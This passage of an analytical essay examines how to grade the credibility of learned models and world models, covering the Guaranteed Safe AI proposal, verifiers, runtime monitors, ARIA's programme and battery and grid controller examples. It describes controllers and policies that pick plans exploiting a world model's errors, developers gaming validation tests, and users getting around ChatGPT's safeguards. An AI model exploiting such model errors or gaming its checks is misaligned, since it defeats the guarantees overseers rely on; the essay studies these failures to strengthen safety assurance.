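Even perfect intervals of this kind describe only how well the network imitates the fire program. *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems* (2026) proposes calling a model with no other evidence a "solver surrogate", and naming the solver in any statement about its accuracy. The wing study shows why. The network followed its parent simulation closely, and most of its error against experiment came from that simulation. Kirsch and colleagues combined the uncertainties as follows:

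U² = U²(numerical) + U²(input) + U²(experiment) + U²(network)

The uncertainty estimate omitted the input term for lack of time and resources, and based the network's term on the variation between 100 training runs. That variation can't reveal an error that all 100 runs share. Much of the experimental data fell outside the resulting uncertainty bands.

The analyst can check her intervals against real temperatures in only 12 burns. If the intervals contained 70% of outcomes instead of 90%, there would still be a 25% chance that at least 10 of the 12 burns would fall inside them.

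*Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (2026) suggests attaching a verification and validation record to every item of training data, so that the data's known limits carry over to the surrogate. The analyst could then see which of her runs used a coarse mesh. She would still need the tests above, because a network can learn poorly even from good data.

### Readiness levels and the case against a separate framework

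*Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) adapted the readiness scale used in spacecraft engineering before Sandia introduced its levels for explanations. Lavin and Renard thought that developers rushed machine learning projects, which led to misuse and failures later. Lavin and others expanded the scheme in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021). A project at level 0 may consist of reading, mathematics and whiteboard sketches, without any data. To leave that level, its team has to state the principles, hypotheses, research plans and data readiness. Like NASA's scale, the scheme follows a project towards ordinary use, so a high level is little evidence about rare conditions such as a deep dent. *RAIL* (2026) presents an automatic classifier for AI readiness levels, which may save assessors time but doesn't remove this limitation.

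In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, Kaizer, the nuclear regulator whose framework for boiling models came up earlier, asks whether learned models need their own framework. He points out that engineers have fitted models to data for over a century. He also objects that most existing frameworks rely on experience and expert judgment, and so may miss errors that nobody has met before. He proposes starting from axioms, basic truths that must hold for a model to be credible, and assessing whether someone can reasonably demonstrate each one. His framework covers models that predict physical values. It treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven models, where people have knowledge beyond the current data.

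This would suit mixed models well. If the analyst replaced only the foam equations with a network, she could assess the whole simulation in one framework instead of scoring the foam in one table and the fire in another. But an expert would still have to judge whether 12 burns of undamaged housings reasonably demonstrate anything about a dented one.

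## The world-model levels in the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing safety guarantees for powerful AI systems on world models. It argues that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

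The proposal has three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks whether the AI system, or an action it proposes, meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI system decides every second how fast to charge a hall of grid-storage batteries. The specification requires every battery to stay below 60 °C. In the world model, each megawatt of charging power warms the batteries by 4 °C. The hall is at 25 °C, and the AI system proposes to charge at 8 megawatts. The verifier calculates 25 + 8 × 4 = 57 °C and approves the plan. But a fan has clogged, and each megawatt now adds 5 °C, so the batteries reach 65 °C. The verifier's calculation was correct, but its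 guarantee is relative to the world model, which did not account for the clogged fan.

### The six levels

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank the ways of obtaining a world model. They have similar scales for specifications and verifiers. The battery examples in the table are invented.

| Level | World model | In the battery hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data and the program | A network trained on last year's records chooses the charging power, and nobody can tell whether it assumes that the fans work |
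| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A second network predicts the temperatures, but nobody can see how it arrives at them |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models made by humans | The generator proposes many explanations of the heating, and engineers check that it gives the textbook one enough probability |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Battery and ventilation specialists go through every cause, equation and probability |
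| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A simple model gives a temperature range for each battery, with a proof that the range includes everything the detailed physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | The control program never orders more than 8 megawatts, whatever the sensors report |

The guarantee at level 5 is very firm but covers little, because without a world model a verifier can only check how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, it can prove that the program never orders 9 megawatts, but not that 8 megawatts is safe when a fan has clogged.

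Dalrymple and colleagues sort the approaches into those that count as Guaranteed Safe AI, those that may count depending on the details, and those that don't. Level 0 can't meet their definition because it gives the verifier no way to predict an action's effects. Level 1 is doubtful at best because they want people to be able to audit or monitor the world model. All the methods they propose for building world models lead to level 2 or higher. Engineers may also mix levels within one system, such as level 5 for the sensors and a lower level for human behaviour.

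Level 2 is meant to address the overconfidence of learned models in new situations. Suppose the generator initially assigns a probability of 90% to theory A and 10% to theory B. In theory A, the temperature rises in proportion to the charging power. Theory B is the same up to 50 °C, but above that the batteries start to heat themselves and catch fire. If the hall has never been above 50 °C, the records fit both theories equally well, so B's probability stays at 10%. The verifier would therefore give the plan that reaches 57 °C a 10% chance of failure and reject it. A single network trained on the same records would probably extend the straight line, which would lead the verifier to approve the plan.

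This only works if the generator has produced theory B. Comparing its output with human-made models shows whether the output is missing something people already know, but doesn't reveal omissions common to both.

### A high level with little evidence

The scale ranks approaches by how much safety they would provide "if successfully implemented". The PCMM instead grades the evidence a team has gathered about one model for one use. A world model can therefore do well on one scale and badly on the other.

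Suppose specialists write a causal model of the hall and approve every line, but never compare it with a measurement. Another team trains a neural network and tests it in 400 charging runs across all seasons. The team makes blind predictions, and outside reviewers check the results. The scores might be:

| | Audited causal model | Tested neural network |
|---|---|---|
| World-model level (0 to 5) | 3 | 1 |
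| PCMM score for physics (0 to 3) | 2 | 0 |
| PCMM score for validation (0 to 3) | 0 | 3 |

On an ordinary day, the operator has better reasons to trust the network than the specialists' model. If a fan clogs and none of the 400 runs included such a fault, the tests are of little help, but the specialists could at least check whether their model includes the fan.

Even a level 4 model needs measurements. The proof may show that the batteries stay below 60 °C if their electrical resistance is at most 2 milliohms. If an old battery's resistance is 3 milliohms, it produces 50% more heat at the same current, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

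### How small errors add up over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. Suppose a verifier has proved, relative to the model, that a system stays safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most e at each step. The model is right about the first step with a probability of at least 1 − e, about the first two with at least (1 − e)², and so on. Therefore

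probability that the system stays safe ≥ (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 0.999^1,000 = 0.368, so a flawless proof guarantees only a 37% probability of safety. With e = 0.000001 and the same n, the probability rises to 99.9%. The real probability may be higher in both cases, because an error in the model might not cause a fire.

The battery controller takes one step per second, so 1,000 steps last 17 minutes. The last column of the table shows how long the operator would have to compare the model with the real hall without finding an error to be 95% confident that e is small enough. The calculation is the same as the one for fatal crashes of driverless vehicles.

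| e | Guarantee for 17 minutes | Guarantee for a year | Error-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | Practically 0 | 50 minutes |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | Practically 0 | 35 days |
| 0.0000000003 | Over 99.999% | 99% | More than 300 years |

The operator could instead test 300 halls for a year, but only if they all resembled the one in question. The formula also requires e to be an upper limit on the chance that the model is wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. If e is only the share of runs in which the model is wrong at a given step, the errors at different steps could all fall in different runs. With e = 0.001, every run of 1,000 steps could then contain an error, so the formula would guarantee nothing.

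A more serious difficulty is that the AI system influences which situations occur. Suppose the world model wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 randomly chosen plans. If the AI system searches 10,000 plans for the most profitable one that the model approves, about 10 of them will be dangerous plans that pass. If hard charging increases both profit and heat, the AI system may well choose one of those 10, although the error rate in random tests would still be 1 in 1,000.

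Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about testing AI systems directly. They expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and say that any test relies on conditions being similar to those in use. That objection applies equally to tests of a world model. The proof shifts the need for testing from the AI system to the world model, which still helps because the operator can reuse the model when a new AI system arrives, and the model may be simpler than the system, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for winning.

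Proof might also replace some of the testing. At level 4, nobody needs to test the laws of heat flow again, so the remaining doubt is about things like the age of the batteries and the condition of the fans. Inspections and sensors can reduce that doubt, but it is unclear how anyone could show that the doubt is as low as 3 in 10 billion per second.

### Whether the world is too complex to model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that nobody can model the world accurately enough, and give three replies.

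*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* first says that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a more uncertain model leads to a weaker guarantee. This is right, but the guarantee may become too weak to use. For example, a model that predicts a temperature between 20 and 90 °C is almost certainly correct, but a verifier using it would reject every plan.

Their next reply is that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But the AI system might have such a model in a form that no human can read. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and having the verifier check every case. In the battery hall, the verifier would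 have to assume that a technician might leave the door open at any moment. A guarantee also has to cover every plan an attacker might try, because the attacker needs only one that works.

Finally, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is probably their best reply. With a world model, the engineers in the battery hall can dispute the figure of 4 °C per megawatt, but at level 0 they would have no stated figure to dispute.

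Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such proofs concern simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and can at best cover short periods. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers had formally verified the design of its landing computer, but had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. He also thought that strong guarantees would need detailed data about the initial state of the world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and favours a mix of approaches, but thinks that many papers claim too much for it.

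Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but says the model has to be *sound* rather than exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 °C is sound if the temperature always stays below 50 °C, even if the model can't predict whether it will be 31 or 44. Such a model also doesn't need complete data on the initial state. Ammann adds that a guarantee doesn't have to mean zero risk, since a proof can also show that the probability of failure is at most 1%.

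She also describes a safeguard in case the model is wrong. A *runtime monitor* compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings while the system operates. If the model predicts 42 to 45 °C and the sensors read 48 °C, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup program that stops the charging. The verifier then only has to prove that, over a short period, the backup could still return the hall to safety.

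The formula gives a higher guarantee for shorter periods. With e = 0.001, the guarantee for 60 seconds is 94% instead of 37%. But a day contains 1,440 such periods, so the risk adds up again unless the monitor detects the errors in between. It can detect a clogged fan in time, because the batteries warm up slowly, but it is no use against a battery that bursts within a second.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that sound models precise enough to be useful are feasible. They liked runtime monitoring, but thought it pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The second criticism is only fair if the guarantee is supposed to be unconditional, because it makes sense to keep checking a world model that a guarantee depends on. The first criticism is harder to answer without a working example from a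 complex setting.

### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, which was to use advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within agreed limits. The programme aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4. Dalrymple wrote that teams of humans must audit these models, because the proofs would treat them as the truth about the environment. He hoped that a demonstration, perhaps in balancing an electricity grid, would help build international consensus for such guarantees.

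In November 2025 the agency dropped the part of the programme meant to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, dates from May 2026. ARIA has moved the £18 million for machine learning to open-source tools that help AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann, now the programme's director, also thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme therefore focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

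Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the world model has much less to cover. For a piece of software, it may only have to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. There is also a precedent in an American military research programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But success with software would be weak evidence that anyone can build a sound model of a battery hall, let alone of an economy.

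The new thesis puts more emphasis on auditing assumptions. As AI agents produce longer proofs, a small, trusted program can check the proofs. People still have to examine the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Ammann wants tools that highlight hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. In the battery hall, such a tool might report that the proof fails if a fan moves less than 2 cubic metres of air per second, and prompt the engineers to check whether that could happen. The engineers also need a good reason to believe that the proof is about the software actually running in the hall.

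Neither the thesis nor level 3 has grades for how thorough an audit is. "Fully audited" at level 3 could mean that two specialists read the model for an afternoon or that they spent a year measuring fans.

Ammann says scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, may have to be checked for consistency instead of correctness. For example, a verifier could prove that the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people in an epidemic model always add up to the total population. The model could pass this check even if its infection rate were wrong by a factor of two.

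## Whether graded credibility could certify a world model for AI safety

A regulator might try to combine the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal with a maturity framework, and grade the evidence behind a world model. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. A claim that an AI system is safe rests on a world model.
2. Assessors can sort the evidence for the world model into elements, such as validation and uncertainty quantification.
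3. They can define levels for each element.
4. The harm that a wrong prediction could cause determines which levels the model needs.
5. Decision makers may rely on a model that reaches those levels.

The first premise comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification, and to overestimate those effects where feasible. For example, if the specification limits deaths, a model that predicts power cuts but not their effect on hospital patients doesn't meet this requirement.

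Sorting the evidence into elements also has support. Sandia has adapted the PCMM's elements to machine learning, and *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) follows the PCMM in treating trustworthiness as a spectrum. The levels are less developed, since Sandia's new levels for machine learning seem to cover only explanations. The PCMM and the FDA both link the required evidence to the consequence of a mistake, but neither gives a formula.

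The last premise has the least support, since even Oberkampf and colleagues don't claim it for the PCMM.

### A ladder for learned simulators

Nobody seems to have made the whole argument explicitly. The nearest attempt is *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, Technical University of Munich, 2026), which deals with world models that generate video. Developers use such models to test a *policy*, the rule by which a robot or vehicle chooses its actions. The paper proposes five levels, and a model must pass each one before it can reach the next.

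| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays coherent |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos |
| L2 | The model is valid under stated conditions and for a stated time, and it detects and refuses anything else |
| L3 | When a test fails, the team can tell whether the policy or the simulator caused the failure |
| L4 | Under the stated conditions, policies that do well in the simulator also do well in reality |

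Test results count as evidence of safety only at L4. Oefinger and colleagues don't score separate elements or link the required level to the possible harm. They offer the ladder as a vocabulary, not a mandatory standard, and haven't yet tested whether the levels are sufficient or in the right order.

They tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista and Epona. They gave each model 400 real driving scenes, each with a command such as "curve left", and used another neural network to identify the manoeuvre in each generated video.

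| | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Videos that show the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos look slightly more realistic, but Epona follows commands much better. A regulator who judged by appearance would choose the wrong model. The driverless shuttle in the earlier example takes 2.7 seconds to stop from 40 km/h, so Vista would lose the path before the shuttle stopped.

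Both models still pass L1, because the rule only requires significantly better results than chance, which is 1 in 8. Vista passes even though two thirds of its videos show the wrong manoeuvre. A level name like "action-robust" may therefore overstate what a model must do to pass.

### A learned model of a power grid

A fictional case shows how the full argument might work. The operator of a regional grid that serves two million people wants an AI controller to set the output of power stations and batteries every four seconds. The grid's frequency should stay near 50 hertz (Hz), and it falls when people use more power than the stations supply. Below 49 Hz, automatic switches start to disconnect neighbourhoods, and the whole region may black out.

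The world model is a neural network that predicts the frequency under any plan the controller proposes. Its developers trained it on 40,000 simulated disturbances and then compared it with 1,100 real ones from the past three years, such as the sudden loss of a power station. It usually predicts the lowest frequency to within 0.03 Hz.

A blackout can kill people, and the operator would approve the controller mainly because of the model. The PCMM's column headings therefore point to level 3 for every element. The operator lowers the requirement for representation to level 2, because a regional total for rooftop solar panels is detailed enough to predict the frequency.

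| Element | Evidence | Assessed | Required | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | The model includes all large stations and lines and some small ones; colleagues reviewed it | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | One built-in equation balances supply and demand; the rest is a fit to data | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Code verification | Version control, regular tests and a few comparisons with known answers | 1 | 3 | 2 |
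| Solution verification | Ten retrained copies agree to within 0.02 Hz on ordinary disturbances; only the developers checked the inputs, and nobody reviewed the work | 1.3 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Model validation | Good agreement with 1,100 real disturbances and with tests of single generators; colleagues reviewed the comparison; no blackout in the data | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | One error range that mixes natural variation with ignorance; the developers assume that stations fail independently | 1 | 3 | 2 |

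The developers could close some of these gaps with more work, by separating the two kinds of uncertainty, hiring outside reviewers and replacing parts of the network with equations. The gap in code verification is partly a fault of the table, because levels 2 and 3 require an order of convergence, which a neural network doesn't have. Validation has the smallest nonzero gap, but that gap is probably the hardest to close, because the operator can't black out the region to collect data.

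### Evidence about the model and evidence about the controller

The scores describe the world model, while the operator wants to approve a controller. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey from October 2026 that cites 163 works, separate these questions. They sort safety evidence by how far its results reach:

| Outcome level | What researchers measure | In the grid |
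|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether predictions and their stated uncertainty are right | The error of 0.03 Hz in the lowest frequency |
| Planning | Whether the model leads to good choices | How often the controller's chosen plans break the 49 Hz limit in a detailed conventional simulation |
| Behaviour | What happens when the system acts | The frequency while the controller runs a small island's grid under supervision |
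| Operational | Whether safety lasts as conditions and software change | How fast staff notice a bad update and restore the old version |

The survey also sorts results into four categories by how directly they concern a world model. E1 evidence comes from tests of the learned model or of its contribution to a decision. E2 evidence concerns a neighbouring part, such as a separate forecast of demand. E3 evidence shows how the complete system behaves without isolating the model's contribution, and E4 evidence is background, such as a general account of how networks fail.

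Wang and colleagues stress that these categories are not scores or a ranking of quality. The comparison with 1,100 disturbances is E1 evidence, but only at the model level. The island trial would provide evidence at the behaviour level, but it would be E3, because a smooth week might be due to the island's spare batteries rather than good predictions.

They also define a *decision-critical error* as one that changes a decision relevant to safety, such as whether a plan is acceptable. Suppose the model predicts a lowest frequency of 49.60 Hz for a plan that actually leads to 49.40 Hz. The error is large, but the plan is safe either way. If the model predicts 49.01 Hz and the frequency actually falls to 48.98 Hz, the error is only 0.03 Hz, but the operator has approved a plan that cuts off customers. All the operator's evidence so far is at the model level, and a PCMM score of 3 for validation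 would not by itself provide evidence beyond that level.

### Blackouts that nobody can stage

To reach level 3 for validation, the operator would have to repeatedly bring the region to the edge of a blackout. It could instead test generators and switches separately, try the controller on an island, and check the model against recordings of blackouts in other countries. These tests would reveal many mistakes, but an island has no long lines to neighbouring regions, and the interaction between regions may turn a fault into a collapse.

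A better reply is to approve the controller only for conditions that the operator has tested, which is the idea behind L2 of the Munich ladder. If demand, weather or the state of the lines goes outside the range of the records, the model returns no prediction and human operators take over. This narrows the certificate to a claim that evidence can support.

The drawback is that the controller hands over just when the grid is in trouble, to people who may have had little recent practice. The model also has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar. Oefinger and colleagues write that no method yet does this reliably for different kinds of robots, and that data on real failures, which L3 requires, are scarce.

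### A controller that looks for the model's errors

Like the battery controller, the grid controller may pick a plan because the model is wrong about it, so the model's average error can be a poor guide to its error on the chosen plan. Suppose the controller compares 1,000 plans that would all work equally well in reality, and the model's errors for them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.03 Hz. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so if the controller picks the plan with the highest predicted frequency, the prediction will be about 0.10 Hz too high.

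*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, proves a more general result. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. When a controller can choose from a continuous range of policies, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in their true order (apart from trivial cases in which every policy is equally good). This is still true if the controller considers only policies that are nearly the best.

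The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title, because it counts even tiny mistakes. A model that confuses a plan leading to 49.412 Hz with one leading to 49.413 Hz is exploitable, but nobody would notice the difference. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead a controller can plan without a serious mistake:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and ε is the largest ranking mistake the operator tolerates. δ is the largest difference between the model's probabilities for what happens next and the true probabilities, across all situations and actions. H is the safe horizon, roughly the number of steps the controller may take into account.

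If the operator tolerates mistakes worth 5% of the highest possible total reward, δ must be no more than about 0.6% to plan 10 steps (40 seconds) ahead, and no more than about 0.05% to plan 100 steps (almost 7 minutes) ahead. This is the best reply to the theorem because it shows that a sufficiently accurate model is safe for short plans. But δ is a worst-case error, so the average error over 1,100 disturbances can't establish it, and the proof covers only models with a finite number of situations and actions.

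The experimental evidence is mixed. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tests a method from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn reward. The program plans a short way ahead in a learned model, acts, and then plans again. On a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, the paper compares the reward the model predicted with the reward the program earned, in ten episodes for each of three training runs. The differences were quite small, probably, the paper suggests, because the plans were short and the program could correct its course at every step. Thirty episodes with a pendulum are weak evidence about a power grid, but this explanation is consistent with the formula.

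In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a policy learned to play an online battle game entirely inside a learned model of the game. In real games it gradually stopped fighting, so its kills, deaths and wins all declined, but none of the measurements inside the model showed this. The model reproduced only 17% of the real game's "stuns", which briefly paralyse a player's character, and characters died 2.4 times as often in the real game as in the model.

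The researchers repaired the model by repeatedly retraining it on the policy's newest real games. They also kept the policy close to the version with the best record in real games, and replaced that version only when a new one beat it in fresh games. This works well where losing does no harm. To do the same, the grid operator would have to let the controller make mistakes on the real grid, which the approval was supposed to prevent.

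*Physical AI* (2026), a review, recommends choosing plan lengths carefully, treating uncertain predictions conservatively, collecting new real data and testing the resulting policy independently. Another safeguard is to accept predictions only for situations close to the data. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a strict limit on this distance discards useful experience, while a loose one admits situations that the model can't predict.

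Jakeman and colleagues point out that a model for design work needs to be accurate only along the path the optimiser takes, whereas a model for risk assessment has to be accurate in many conditions. A maturity table's descriptor for validation could therefore require tests of plans that the controller itself selected. The operator could run the 500 plans the controller ranks highest through the detailed conventional simulation and count how many break the limit. Someone would have to repeat the test after each change to the controller, because the new version may select different plans.

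### Learned simulators checked against robots

Researchers who use learned video simulators to rank robot policies have begun to check the rankings by running the same policies in a reference environment and comparing the success rates. *RoboWorld* (2026), *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) use real robots as the reference. *PrimeSim* (2026), *DreamTrue* (2026) and *BWM* (2026) use a conventional simulator, so good agreement shows only that the learned simulator reproduces the conventional one's results.

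| Learned simulator | Reference | Policies and trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Real-world ranking | 8 policies | Correlation 0.989; rank correlation 0.970 |
| *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* | Real robots | 4 types of policy at several stages of training; 4 tasks with 20 starting positions each | Strong positive correlations; scores slightly too high |
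| *Persistent Robot World Models* | Real robots | 3 policies and 3 tasks; 5 real and 11 simulated runs for each pair | Higher correlation than an earlier model; tasks look too easy |
| *PrimeSim* | Conventional simulator | 8 policies, 300 runs each | Correlation 0.99; rank correlation 1.00; average gap 2.8 points |
| *DreamTrue* | Conventional simulator | 4 policies, 240 runs in total | Rank correlation 0.937; average gap 7.1 points |
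| *BWM* | Conventional simulator | 5 policies | Correlation 0.978, against 0.483 to 0.986 for five other learned simulators |

These results are encouraging. *RoboWorld* needed only 100 hours on a graphics processor to reproduce a ranking that otherwise takes many trials with real robots. With eight policies, its correlation of 0.989 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.94 to 0.998, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. With five policies, a correlation of 0.978 has a much wider interval, roughly 0.70 to 0.999, so the small differences between the best simulators in that test mean little.

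A correlation is also unaffected by errors that affect all policies in the same way. Suppose three grid controllers would cause 1, 2 and 4 blackouts per century, and the model predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The correlation is 1, but the model understates the blackout rate tenfold. The model is good enough for choosing the best controller but not for deciding whether any of them is safe. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore calls for a learned simulator to preserve the policies' success rates and risks as well as their order.

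Several of these simulators overestimated success. In the *DreamTrue* comparison, the baseline model often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had actually failed. But a reference model in the *PrimeSim* test underestimated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, so an operator can't correct for such errors by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

The comparisons provide little evidence about controllers that search for errors in the simulator. The policies in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* learned from real data, so they could not learn the simulator's weaknesses. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*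 (2026) therefore recommends also checking whether policies trained inside a simulator improve in reality.

### People and machines that adapt

The grid model was trained on records of how people behaved before the AI controller existed. Suppose the controller lowers the price of electricity at night. In the records, a lower price led a few thousand drivers to charge their cars, spread over several hours. After a year, however, most drivers have an app that starts charging the moment the price drops. If 60,000 cars each begin to draw 7 kilowatts in the same second, demand jumps by 420 megawatts, as much as a power station supplies. The model was right about how drivers used to behave, but the controller's policy has changed their behavior.

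Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that rules based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive once they get used to driverless cars, and advise developers to assume that conditions will change. Researchers at the University of York argue that a model of correlations is therefore not enough for safety assurance, which needs a causal model of what happens when someone deliberately changes the conditions.

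The operator's best reply is to calculate the most that people could do instead of predicting what they will do. If the region has 60,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts, the jump can't exceed 420 megawatts, whatever the apps do. The same method works for another company's AI system that trades electricity, because its batteries have a maximum output. The guarantee holds however behaviour changes, but the operator has to pay for 420 megawatts of reserve that it may rarely need, and recount the chargers every year. This reply is much weaker where no physical limit exists, as with rumours or financial panics.

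### Weekly updates and tests that developers know

If a panel needs six weeks to assess the grid model and the developers retrain it every week, the score will always describe an outdated version. The researchers with the battle game kept their policy from exploiting the model by retraining the model frequently. The grid operator may therefore have to choose between a model retrained often enough to keep the controller from exploiting it and one that a panel has assessed.

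The panel could instead assess the procedure for updates. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of automatic tests, and the panel would return only after a major change, much as the FDA can agree to certain changes in advance. The survey's operational level would be useful here because it includes whether updates make the system worse and whether staff can restore an earlier version. But if a faulty update made the model approve 1 in 100 dangerous plans, 200 independent tests with such plans would miss the fault 13% of the time.

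Developers will also learn which tests they must pass. They could train the model on those 200 cases, or add hundreds of mild disturbances to the validation data so that the average error falls from 0.03 to 0.02 Hz. Either would raise the score without making the model better at predicting dangerous events.

Some rules make this harder. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, rates 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 and grades the evidence for each rating separately. Judges can't choose the evidence grade because the source determines it, with code counting for more than documentation. A safety rule that exists only in the agent's written instructions gets a rating of 1 at most. For the grid, assessors could choose new test cases each time and require blind predictions.

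Working to the score can help. If the descriptor for a 3 requires accurate blind predictions of the most severe disturbances on record, developers who want that score have to produce them, and the operator benefits whatever the developers' motives. The danger is descriptors that developers can satisfy with less work than intended, for example by submitting an analysis that is long but not "comprehensive" as required.

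### A level is not a limit on the probability of harm

Even if the developers close every gap and the grid model scores 3 for all six elements, a regulator who requires the model to approve a dangerous plan less than once in 1,000 years still won't know whether it does. *AgentStripes* makes the same point about its own grades, which order the evidence by strength but don't give the probability that a rating is correct.

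The test record doesn't supply the missing number either. If the model approved no dangerous plan during the 1,100 disturbances, the calculation used for fatal crashes gives, with 95% confidence, an upper limit of three such approvals in three years, or one a year. That is 1,000 times what the regulator allows. Guaranteed Safe AI needs an even smaller number, because its formula multiplies the chances of error over thousands of steps.

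Each credibility level for world models could specify a range of permitted failure rates, as the "safety integrity levels" do in IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial control systems that Dalrymple and colleagues mention. But someone would first have to show that models at a given level fail that rarely, and no one seems to have made even the simpler comparison between maturity scores and prediction errors.

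The operator can still use levels to decide which numbers to take seriously. Suppose the developers claim that the model errs less than once in a million steps, but they assumed that power stations fail independently, when a single storm can disable several. A score of 1 for uncertainty quantification is then a good reason to reject the claim. The operator could reasonably refuse to approve the controller because of a low score. To approve it, the operator would need not only a high score but also tests of the controller's own plans, a limit on the conditions in which it may act, and a backup that works when the model is wrong.
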